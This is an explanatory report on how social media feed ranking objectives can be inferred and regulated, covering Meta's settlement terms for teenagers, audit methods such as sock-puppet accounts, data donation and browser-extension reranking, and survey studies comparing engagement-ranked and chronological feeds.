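California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) summarises the main terms. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, and EPIC, a privacy group, add some details. These are the terms that bear on how long teenagers use the apps, what they see, or what outsiders can learn:

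| Term | What Meta must do | Effect on the ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Stop users under 18 after two hours across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent lifts the limit | None |
| Night block | Block users under 18 from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | None |
| Non-personalised feed | Let teenagers switch to a chronological feed, and let parents make it the default | Removes the objective, but only for those who switch |
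| Content safety | Maintain, review and improve existing protections for teenagers | May hide or demote some posts |
| Independent auditor | Give the auditor wide access to information; the auditor reports regularly and may take concerns to the attorneys general | None directly |
| Public statements | Make no false or misleading statements about its safety features | None |

None of the terms in these accounts limits what Meta's models may predict, how heavily the formula may weight viewing time, or which results may justify releasing a ranking change, and none requires Meta to publish this information. A teenager who keeps the default feed will still see posts in the order Meta's ranking system produces, for up to two hours a day.

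More disclosure is most likely to come through the auditor. PBS News reports that the auditor will assess how Meta implements the safety features and how effective they are. If the auditor wanted to know why teenagers kept reaching the daily limit, it might well ask what the feed optimises, and it would have strong powers to find out. But that question goes beyond checking that the limit works, and the auditor's reports to the attorneys general need not become public. EPIC says the audits will last five years, and Calvert says Meta's obligations will last ten.

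The ban on misleading statements about safety features could also matter. The states could argue that it applied if Meta announced that the teenage feed was safe because no team had a goal for time spent. It would be harder to apply to a general remark that Instagram ranks posts by "value".

### Can a time limit change what the feed maximises?

A limit changes how much Meta can gain by keeping people longer. Suppose an app has three teenage users and tests a ranking change that makes each of them want to stay 10% longer:

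| User | No limit: before → after | Two-hour limit: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 → 33 minutes | 30 → 33 minutes |
| Medium | 90 → 99 minutes | 90 → 99 minutes |
| Heavy | 200 → 220 minutes | 120 → 120 minutes |
| **Average** | **106.7 → 117.3 (+10%)** | **80 → 84 (+5%)** |

The limit protects the heavy user, who loses 80 minutes a day and no longer contributes to the test result. It also halves the apparent benefit of the change. But the result is still positive, so a company that releases any change that adds minutes would still release this one, and lighter users would drift towards the limit.

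Instagram's own average is far below two hours. Even the 46 minutes in the milestones is well under half of that, so the limit still leaves a lot of room for average use to grow.

Critics have raised a related objection, PBS News reports, that teenagers who reach the limit may put down their phones but feel distressed because the way the platform works makes them crave more. In the terms of the two-selves model, the settlement cuts off a long session without making the content less moreish. A rule about the ranking objective could instead require Meta to show, for example, that changes to the teenage feed do not increase the share of sessions that people regret.

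One of the smaller terms could at least produce useful evidence. Meta says teenagers will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested this kind of interruption to test whether people are scrolling for longer than they want to. Meta will be able to see how many teenagers leave at each prompt, and use that number to compare versions of its ranking system.

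EPIC considers the settlement an improvement but objects that most of its requirements resemble laws a growing number of states already have, and that many overlap with tools Meta already claims to offer. According to Daily Journal, Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise their accounts. She still approved the agreement, saying she would not prolong such complicated litigation "for a tweak".

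Meta presents the terms as a new standard for the industry and has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt them. Meta has a commercial reason to want this, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open another app. Tech Policy Press puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. Meta will owe about $5.3 billion more only if both rivals introduce similar time limits, night blocks and age checks. According to Calvert, each rival must also pay a similar amount. If these conditions are met, the daily limit for teenagers on Meta's apps would fall to one hour and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The judge questioned how likely this was, because neither rival was a party to the case.

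## How can outsiders test what a feed optimises?

Leaks and trials have mostly produced documents that are years old, so researchers usually have to study the feed itself to find out what it optimises now. They try to infer what the ranking system rewards from which posts appear and in what order.

### One order, many possible objectives

Suppose an app shows one user these three invented clips, in this order, and a researcher somehow knows the app's predictions for each:

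| Clip | Expected viewing time | Chance of "worth my time" |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair | 50 seconds | 80% |
| Football highlights | 30 seconds | 60% |
| Film parody | 10 seconds | 30% |

An app would produce this order whether it ranked purely by viewing time, purely by user-reported value, or by any mixture of the two. The researcher therefore can't tell from the order of these clips which objective the app has.

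The researcher needs a clip on which the two objectives disagree, such as a prank video with an expected viewing time of 40 seconds and a 20% chance of "worth my time". If the app adds the two predictions together, the prank's position shows roughly how it trades one against the other:

| Position of the prank | How much viewing a 100% chance of "worth my time" is equivalent to |
|---|---|
| Second | Less than 25 seconds |
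| Third | Between 25 and 300 seconds |
| Last | More than 300 seconds |

More clips of this kind would narrow the range. Outsiders can infer only the ratio between the weights from the order, because doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged.

Outside researchers don't know a platform's predictions and can't see the posts it considered but left out. They also can't tell whether a post is low in the feed because of its score or because of a later adjustment, like the one X makes to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

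People also often confuse what a system learns from with what it is designed to increase. If an app shows more cat videos to someone who watches them to the end, it may be maximising viewing time. But an app that ranked only by predicted likes would probably do the same, because people who finish cat videos are more likely to like the next one. Facebook's models use the phone's battery level as a signal, but that is not evidence that Facebook is trying to maximise battery level.

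Comparing a feed with an alternative ranking can rule out some objectives. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label posts in people's X feeds according to 19 basic human values, such as caring and achievement. Participants chose which values to promote, and the researchers reordered the posts to match. They compared the new order with X's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of posts in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

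Across 188 feeds, the average was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on only about 53% of pairs. X was clearly not ordering posts by these values, but many other objectives would produce an order almost unrelated to them.

A researcher who recovered a platform's exact formula would still not know its release rule. For example, an exact copy of the formula used by Plaza, the invented app, would seem to confirm the app's misleading announcement about time spent.

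Researchers can get more evidence by changing something, or by collecting feeds from people who behave differently:

| Method | What researchers change | What they observe |
|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | The behaviour of an imitation user | The feed that this user gets |
| Data donation | Nothing | What real users saw and did |
| Browser extension | The posts in real users' feeds | How those users respond |
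| Experiment with the platform | The platform's own ranking | How users respond on all their devices |

### Accounts that imitate users

A sock-puppet account is one that researchers run, usually with software, to imitate a user and record what the feed shows. Its advantage is that the researchers know everything the account has done.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked TikTok's explanations of why it recommends particular videos by collecting them with automated accounts and comparing them with each account's behaviour. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account.

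This result avoids the inference problem because the explanation referred to a specific action that the researchers knew the account had not taken. They didn't need to know anything about TikTok's formula. The result doesn't show why TikTok recommended those videos. A separate system may pick explanations from a list after ranking, or TikTok may use one message for several kinds of behaviour. In either case, users could not rely on the explanations to learn what had influenced their feeds. Mousavi and colleagues also found that explanations always included generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, which do little to explain why TikTok chose that video for that person.

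Measuring how much each kind of behaviour affects a feed is harder. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier tests using pairs of new accounts. Both accounts in a pair scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. In most tests, only one of them watched certain videos for longer, liked them or followed their creators. The researchers then checked how far the two feeds diverged.

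Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas earlier studies had found that following a creator did. But when they requested the test accounts' records from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, while most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same data was missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through TikTok's website. TikTok's ranking system may therefore have ignored those likes and follows, in which case the test compared watching a video with doing nothing.

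The results also depended on how the researchers measured personalisation. One measure was how far the popularity of recommended videos fell, because a feed that fits a particular person should contain more niche content. Popularity fell by only 2% for an account that watched randomly chosen videos for longer, compared with 38% for the control accounts, so watching for longer seemed to make feeds less personal. When the researchers compared hashtags instead, watching for longer had the strongest effect.

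Two accounts that behaved identically still got very different feeds, with an average hashtag similarity of 10%, compared with 35% in a study more than three years earlier. A single pair of accounts can therefore differ a lot by chance. TikTok also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, tested whether TikTok accounts could remove an unwanted topic from their feeds. Tapping "Not interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but once the accounts stopped signalling a lack of interest, the topic came back and dominated many of their feeds. This suggests that TikTok treats the tap as temporary evidence about a person's interests. The result doesn't establish whether TikTok brings the topic back to increase viewing time or because its models predict that the person's tastes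 have changed.

A sock-puppet test could reveal more about the objective by making two signals conflict. An account could watch videos of arguments to the end without liking them, and like baking videos but stop watching after a few seconds. If its feed filled with arguments, viewing time would probably have a large weight in the ranking. The test would be imperfect because few real people behave like that, and the platform's models might predict the account's behaviour badly.

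### How unrealistic accounts distort the results

Researchers must decide how many accounts a sock puppet follows and how far it scrolls. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) tested how much these choices matter by simulating a platform like Twitter. Because they built the ranking system themselves, they knew its objective and could compare it with what an audit would find.

Researchers trained models to predict likes and retweets, using data from volunteers who installed a browser add-on. They then simulated feeds for 6,363 real Twitter accounts over 15 days, using posts from people those accounts followed. Each account got one feed ranked by the sum of the two predictions and another with the newest posts first.

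One thing an auditor might measure is how much older the posts in the ranked feed are:

| Simulated accounts | Median age, newest first | Median age, ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Follow 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Follow a realistic number of accounts | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| See 10 posts per session | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| See 50 posts per session | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours |

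Posts in the ranked feed are less than twice as old as those in the chronological feed when an account follows few others, but almost six times as old when it follows a realistic number. Someone who follows a thousand accounts has plenty of posts from the past hour, so their chronological feed is very fresh, while the ranked feed can still pick popular posts from earlier in the day. One earlier audit probably underestimated the effect of ranking on the age of posts, because its sock puppets followed fewer than 60 accounts, while three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150.

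Short sessions have the opposite effect. An auditor who collected ten posts per session would find ranked posts 11 times as old as chronological ones, but collecting 50 would lower the ratio to four. The ranking formula is the same in all four rows.

The simulation also shows how easily an auditor could infer an objective that doesn't exist. The ranking formula contained only predicted likes and retweets, but across all users, the ranked feed showed posts by far-right members of the French parliament 70% more often than the chronological feed did. An auditor might conclude from this difference that the platform favoured the far right.

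When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided users by their politics, they found that ranking mostly showed people more posts from politicians they already agreed with. Users on the far left, for example, saw 42% more posts from communist members and 31% fewer from centrists. Surprisingly, far-left users also saw more posts from some far-right politicians, who shared their hostility to elites.

The simulated platform was much simpler than a real one. It showed no posts from strangers, gave likes and retweets equal weight, and did not learn from what users did during the simulation. The exact numbers may not apply to X, but auditors should still vary these settings before attributing a result to a platform.

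A chronological feed favours people who post often, so it isn't a neutral baseline. If a ranked feed shows fewer posts than a chronological one from a newspaper that publishes 200 times a day, the ranking system may not be designed to demote that newspaper.

### Data that users donate

Researchers can avoid the problem of unrealistic behaviour by studying real people. European data protection law gives users the right to a copy of their records, which they can donate to researchers.

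In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used records from 347 people who had together viewed 4.9 million different videos. They analysed the first 1,000 recommendations for each of the 220 people who had that many. A video counted as personalised if it matched the person's earlier activity in one of seven ways, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the person had liked among the previous 50.

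Slightly more than half of the videos matched users' known interests. Some would have matched by chance, so the researchers shuffled videos between users, and about 20% still matched. For automated accounts that acted at random, 31% matched. The researchers concluded that TikTok had used people's known interests to choose 30% to 50% of the videos.

They then compared the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds and the quarter with the least:

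| | Least personalised | Most personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that counted as personalised | 31% | 74% |
| Videos the person liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from creators the person followed | 2% | 30% |
| Average share of each video watched | 84% | 93% |

Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that liking and following were the main drivers of personalisation and that watching mattered less. However, the differences in likes and follows come partly from how they are defined. A person who likes 14% of videos has about seven liked videos among the previous 50, while one who likes 3% has one or two. The first person's next video is therefore more likely to share a hashtag with a liked one, even if TikTok ignores likes. Shuffling the videos gives an average rate of chance matches for everyone, so it doesn't correct for this difference between the groups.

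Causation could also run the other way, because people probably like more videos once TikTok's recommendations match their tastes. Almost everyone watched most of each video, so watch time varied too little to reveal much about its effect.

The study is therefore weak evidence about which actions TikTok's system uses most, and even weaker evidence about its objective. Mosnar and colleagues' results point the other way, but their study is missing likes and follows. Neither study can show whether TikTok's formula gives more weight to predicted likes or predicted viewing time. In a newer study of donated TikTok data, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) state that they do not aim to reverse-engineer the algorithm.

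Donated data is better suited to describing what people actually see. Researchers can also combine it with surveys, as Smitha Milli's team did to study how Twitter's recommendations made people feel. The main weaknesses are that volunteers may be unusual and that their records omit videos TikTok could have shown them but didn't.

### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

A browser extension can change a feed before it reaches the user's screen. EurekAlert! compares the method to an ad blocker. Researchers can use such an extension to run a randomised experiment on real users without the platform's permission.

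Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used an extension to reorder X's For You feed for American Democrats and Republicans. Science published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The experiment worked like this:

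1. When a participant opened X, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server.
2. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising.
3. For some participants, the server moved these posts far down the feed. For others, it added more of them. Control groups kept X's order, with the same delay of about three seconds.
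4. After three days without changes and seven days with them, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Among the 1,256 people who completed the study, those who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Seeing fewer of these posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions.

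This is good evidence that the order of posts can affect people's feelings, at least for a week in an election season, but only indirect evidence about X's objective. If removing polarising posts made people use X less, a system that maximised use would tend to show such posts, even if nobody at X wanted to make people angry.

Piccardi and colleagues found that showing people fewer polarising posts had no statistically significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reshares, and suggest that any effect would be small. But their experiment could easily have missed effects that matter to a platform. People in the treatment group liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a relative fall of 16%. They averaged 1.49 daily sessions, compared with 1.53, a fall of nearly 3%. These differences may be due to chance. But Meta approved a term in Instagram's formula because it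 raised sessions by 0.066%, an effect many times too small for this experiment to detect.

In a much larger and longer test, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the alternatives moved constructive posts up, and others added news or replaced political posts. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect.

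The results for time are more useful for judging the platforms' objectives:

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| X | +0.32 minutes |

The increase in active time on X suggests that its feed had not been maximising that time, whether because X had another objective or because its predictions were imperfect. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so some people may have just switched from using X on their phones. The extension also added posts that X might not have considered for those users.

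The falls in time spent on Facebook and Reddit are harder to interpret. They are consistent with those platforms optimising for time, but users might also spend less time on a feed carefully tuned for visits or survey answers if outsiders rearranged it.

A browser extension cannot reach the phone apps that many people mainly use, and it usually has access only to posts the platform has already selected. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full supply of posts, so they took the extra polarising ones from other participants' feeds. Many participants also drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension in the larger study, 3,739 answered the final survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

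### Experiments run with the platform

A platform can avoid most of these limits by changing its own ranking for a random group of users and sharing the results. Meta did this during the 2020 US election. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the political scientist Andrew Guess and 16 other academics worked with Meta researchers, using data that did not identify individuals.

In an experiment from September 24 to December 23, 2020, researchers switched randomly chosen users from ranked to chronological feeds and compared them with users who kept the ranked feed. Related experiments reduced reshared posts, demoted sources that shared the user's politics, or removed political ads. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

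In the experiment, people with chronological feeds used the platforms significantly less, as one would expect if Meta had tuned its ranking to bring people back. This matches the companies' own long-running comparisons. But both the experiment and those comparisons tested the whole ranking system, so they can't isolate the effect of predicted engagement.

The chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of such untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. The team wrote that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as rising polarisation, and many readers found the study reassuring.

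### The dispute over emergency measures

In their letter to Science, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Facebook's ranking had changed during the experiment. Around the start of November 2020, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to reduce the spread of false claims about the election. The control group therefore had an unusually strict version of the ranked feed for part of the study.

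Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from a separate dataset of news links that people viewed on Facebook. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021.

To estimate roughly how much the emergency measures could matter, suppose that 10% of the content in chronological feeds was untrustworthy. The ranked feed's share was 40.9% lower, which would make it 5.9%. If the measures cut that share by 24% for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, it would have averaged about 6.8% without them. The ranked feed would then have had 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41%.

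On these assumptions, Facebook's normal ranking still did better than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin. The correction could be larger or smaller, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sources, while the original team counted posts from users with two or more reports against them. Election falsehoods may also have surged after the vote, which would make the effect of the measures harder to isolate.

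Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original team agreed its results applied only to the ranking Facebook used at the time. The team said it had warned readers of this in the paper, and maintained that its overall conclusions still stood. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

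*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later paper by the critics, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The objection is fair, because readers warned only that another ranking system might give different results would not know that the system changed halfway through the experiment, or in which direction.

Meta funded the research and supplied 12 of the paper's co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its ranking to look better if it knows researchers are studying it. They do not show that Meta did this, and the company had an obvious reason to act against false claims after a disputed election. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* criticises Meta for distorting the results in its favour when presenting them, and argues that many headlines repeated Meta's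 version.

The problem has continued in later papers from the project. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that the control group in a newer study also had the emergency measures. That study counted a source as trustworthy unless Meta's detection process had caught it. UTS reports that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught. A low exposure figure could therefore partly reflect weak detection.

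Anyone with access to the original data could test the main criticism by comparing the ranked and chronological groups before and after November 3. If the gap in untrustworthy content was much smaller before that date, the emergency measures probably caused much of the published result.

Outsiders can rarely test what a feed optimises because platforms do not publish a dated record of their ranking changes. Academics often register their plans before an experiment so that others can check whether the plans changed later. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms have no similar practice, and that the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 measures began or what each one did.

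## Do users value what engagement-based ranking selects?

Researchers can collect the posts in people's feeds and ask them whether they want those posts, even without knowing how the ranking system works. In 2023, Twitter users very slightly preferred the ranked feed to a chronological one, but they preferred the chronological feed's political posts. In later studies, researchers have asked users of X, Facebook and Reddit about their values, their experience of the apps and their lives in general.

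### Ranked and chronological tweets in one survey

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American adults in February 2023 through a website for paid survey work. Participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. The study worked like this:

1. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in the participant's ranked timeline and covered the page so that the participant could not see them.
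2. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed.
3. The participant rated all these tweets in random order. On average, 2.35 of the ten appeared in both timelines, and people rated those only once.

People could take part up to four times, which gave the researchers 1,730 pairs of timelines.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the wording of the questions. Participants rated how angry, anxious, happy or sad each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. For tweets about a political or social issue, they also answered questions about the tweet's leaning and any hostility towards the other side. To record their stated preference, the survey asked whether they wanted to see tweets like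 this one on Twitter, and they could answer yes, no or "indifferent".

The researchers measured differences between the timelines in standard deviations, based on how much the average rating of a chronological timeline varied from person to person. If those averages follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 moves a typical timeline from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, while an effect of 0.06 moves it only to the 52nd.

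| Ranked timeline compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked timeline also contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). After reading its tweets, people felt worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08).

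The hostility figure is an average over all tweets, with non-political ones counted as zero, so it could rise just because the ranked timeline had more political tweets. But those tweets were also much angrier than the political tweets in the chronological timeline, so their number probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

The ranked timeline made readers feel happier (0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and to reduce the negative emotions, because platforms test their ranking systems for retention and pleasant feeds should bring people back. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline.

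### Why the result differs for political tweets

It may seem odd that people preferred the ranked timeline overall but disliked its choice of political tweets. This invented example shows how both can be true, with yes counted as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1:

| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 3 political tweets | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average for 7 other tweets | 0.40 | 0.55 |
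| **Average for all 10** | **0.37** | **0.415** |

The ranking system chooses worse political tweets but better tweets about everything else, and there are more of the latter.

This study therefore shows that engagement-based ranking had a tiny advantage by this measure, not that people dislike what it shows them. Although Twitter had detailed records of everyone's behaviour, its choices were only 0.06 standard deviations better than showing the newest tweets. The chronological timeline was a fairly demanding comparison, though, because people had chosen to follow every account in it.

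The political result is also an average across people. Some participants presumably enjoyed angry tweets about their opponents and wanted more of them.

### What if Twitter had ranked by the answers?

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third timeline. They kept the ten tweets each person rated highest out of roughly 20, breaking ties at random.

People wanted the tweets in this timeline more than those in the ranked timeline, which was expected because the researchers had selected them on that basis. The tweets also expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, were less partisan, and were less likely to express hostility towards political opponents.

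The timeline ranked by users' stated preferences was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Users saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

A simple change to the ranking reduced this side effect. Users had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied. Breaking these ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. A platform that did this would be following users' answers but applying a goal of its own when tweets tie.

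A real platform might get different results because it could choose from far more than 20 tweets, and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Twitter had selected half the tweets in the experiment because it expected engagement. The researchers also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to rely mostly on rough predictions of them, so the improvement in a working system would probably be smaller.

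### Do X's choices match people's values?

A person's answer about one tweet depends partly on their mood and the tweet itself. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked instead about values people hold in general. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, using quotas to match the country's mix of ethnicity, gender and party.

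Participants reported how much they cared about each of the 19 basic values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used to reorder feeds. A browser extension collected their For You feeds and recent posts from accounts they followed, and a language model trained on human judgements scored the posts for the same values. The researchers then estimated whether a post from a followed account was more likely to reach the For You feed if it expressed a particular value:

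| Group of values | Examples | Association with reaching For You |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Tradition, obeying rules, a secure society | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independence, new experiences | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, concern for all people, protecting nature | −0.054 |

These numbers come from a statistical model, and a positive number means that X tended to promote posts expressing those values. "Conservation" is a psychological term that covers more than conservative politics.

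The researchers compared these results with what people said they valued, using a rank correlation that, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with people's own values, with no difference between the parties. The values that X promoted had an average correlation of −0.15.

The negative correlation is weak. Suppose someone ranks five values in the order caring, nature, freedom, tradition, power. If a feed promoted tradition most, then freedom, caring, power and nature, the correlation between the two rankings would be −0.2. The feed wouldn't follow the person's priorities, but it wouldn't reverse them either.

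The results differed by party and by type of engagement:

| Compared with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X promoted, repeat study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but often replied to posts that did not. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop, in which someone replies angrily to a post, X counts the reply as interest and shows them similar posts, and they reply again. Democrats might be more exposed to this loop because the most popular posts on X tended to express values closer to Republicans'.

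Part of the party gap may have a simpler explanation, though both explanations could be true. If X promotes tradition and order for everybody, its feed will fit Republicans' values better than Democrats' even if angry replies have no effect on the ranking.

The evidence about replies is particularly thin. The researchers analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, but only 6.8% of these, about 65, were replies, and they were divided between two parties. The researchers acknowledge that the proposed loop still needs to be tested in an experiment.

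Stanford HAI overstates the research in its summary by claiming that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which made up 93% of engagement, matched people's values fairly well. The measure of what X promoted covers only posts from followed accounts, so it can't show whether strangers' posts in a For You feed fit people's values better or worse.

People may also want to see posts that don't match their values. Someone who cares deeply about protecting nature, for example, may want to read about a politician who does not. Participants thought the posts X chose were closer to their values than they actually were, with average correlations of 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats. They may not have noticed the mismatch, or it may have mattered less to them than the researchers assumed.

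### X's answer about angry replies

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support to the idea of a loop. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that predicting replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make them angry. He said X knew that angry replies led to more such posts.

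Bier added that this was "no longer true" because a month earlier X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. In the August code, the increase for mutual followers is from 5 to 20, which is 15 points but only fourfold.

The change could still have helped, since moving friends' posts up pushes other posts down. But it does not reduce the reward for provoking a reply from a stranger. In August, a predicted reply to a stranger's post still had ten times the weight of a predicted like, down from 27 times in 2023. Someone who follows few friends on X would therefore benefit less from the change.

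### Tests of less hostile rankings

Asking people about posts they have already received cannot show how they would react to a different feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the large browser-extension experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, gave people different feeds for up to six months. Outside teams designed three of its five ranking systems for a competition, and the organisers added two simpler ones:

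| Ranking system | What it did | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
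| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources | −0.044 |

All five estimates, given in standard deviations, pointed towards less hostility, but the differences between the systems were too small to show which worked best. Taken together, the systems narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Part of that change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which some people may not consider an improvement. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points.

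People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's survey plan, *Dependent Variables*, lists the four questions behind this measure. People reported whether, in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on the platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world.

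Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may upset people and that posts contradicting their beliefs can be unpleasant to read. These systems also brought in posts from accounts people did not follow, perhaps replacing posts they valued. The system that ranked insults lower and constructive posts higher had no significant effect on experience, so reducing hostility does not necessarily make a feed worse to use.

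These results are a warning against assuming that replacing engagement-based ranking will make users happier. But none of the five systems ranked posts by what each user wanted, so the experiment did not fairly test that approach. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers also admit in their summary of the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that they had no proper round of user testing. Companies, by contrast, have spent years adjusting the feeds that these systems were competing with.

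The experiment found no effect on general well-being. To measure this, it asked people to rate statements about things like feeling cheerful or waking up rested. Changing the order of posts on a desktop computer was unlikely to make much difference to how well people slept, so this result is weak evidence about whether they preferred the new feeds. Short surveys within the feed also found no significant effects.

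The title of the organisers' summary somewhat overstates the findings. Active time rose on X but fell on Facebook and Reddit. Someone who used all three and experienced the average effect on each would spend about 15 fewer seconds a day on them in total. That is a small loss for less hostility, though platforms have acted on smaller changes. On X, Diverse Approval significantly reduced the time people spent, while the other systems increased it. Whether a less hostile feed reduces use therefore depends on both the platform and the replacement ranking system.

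### Why do people keep the ranked feed?

X users can switch from the ranked feed to a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that 76% of their participants were using the ranked feed, which X showed by default, when the study began. The other 24% had deliberately changed a setting. This is weak evidence that most participants preferred the ranked feed, because many of those using it may never have considered the alternative.

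In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American X users to one feed or the other and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people answered questions about their use of X. This table shows the share who said they were using it at least as much as before:

| Feed before the study | Assigned the ranked feed | Assigned the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 82.1% | 76.8% |
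| Ranked | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Among people who had previously chosen the chronological feed, moving to the ranked feed increased a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations compared with similar people who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had started on the ranked feed, moving to the chronological one reduced engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance.

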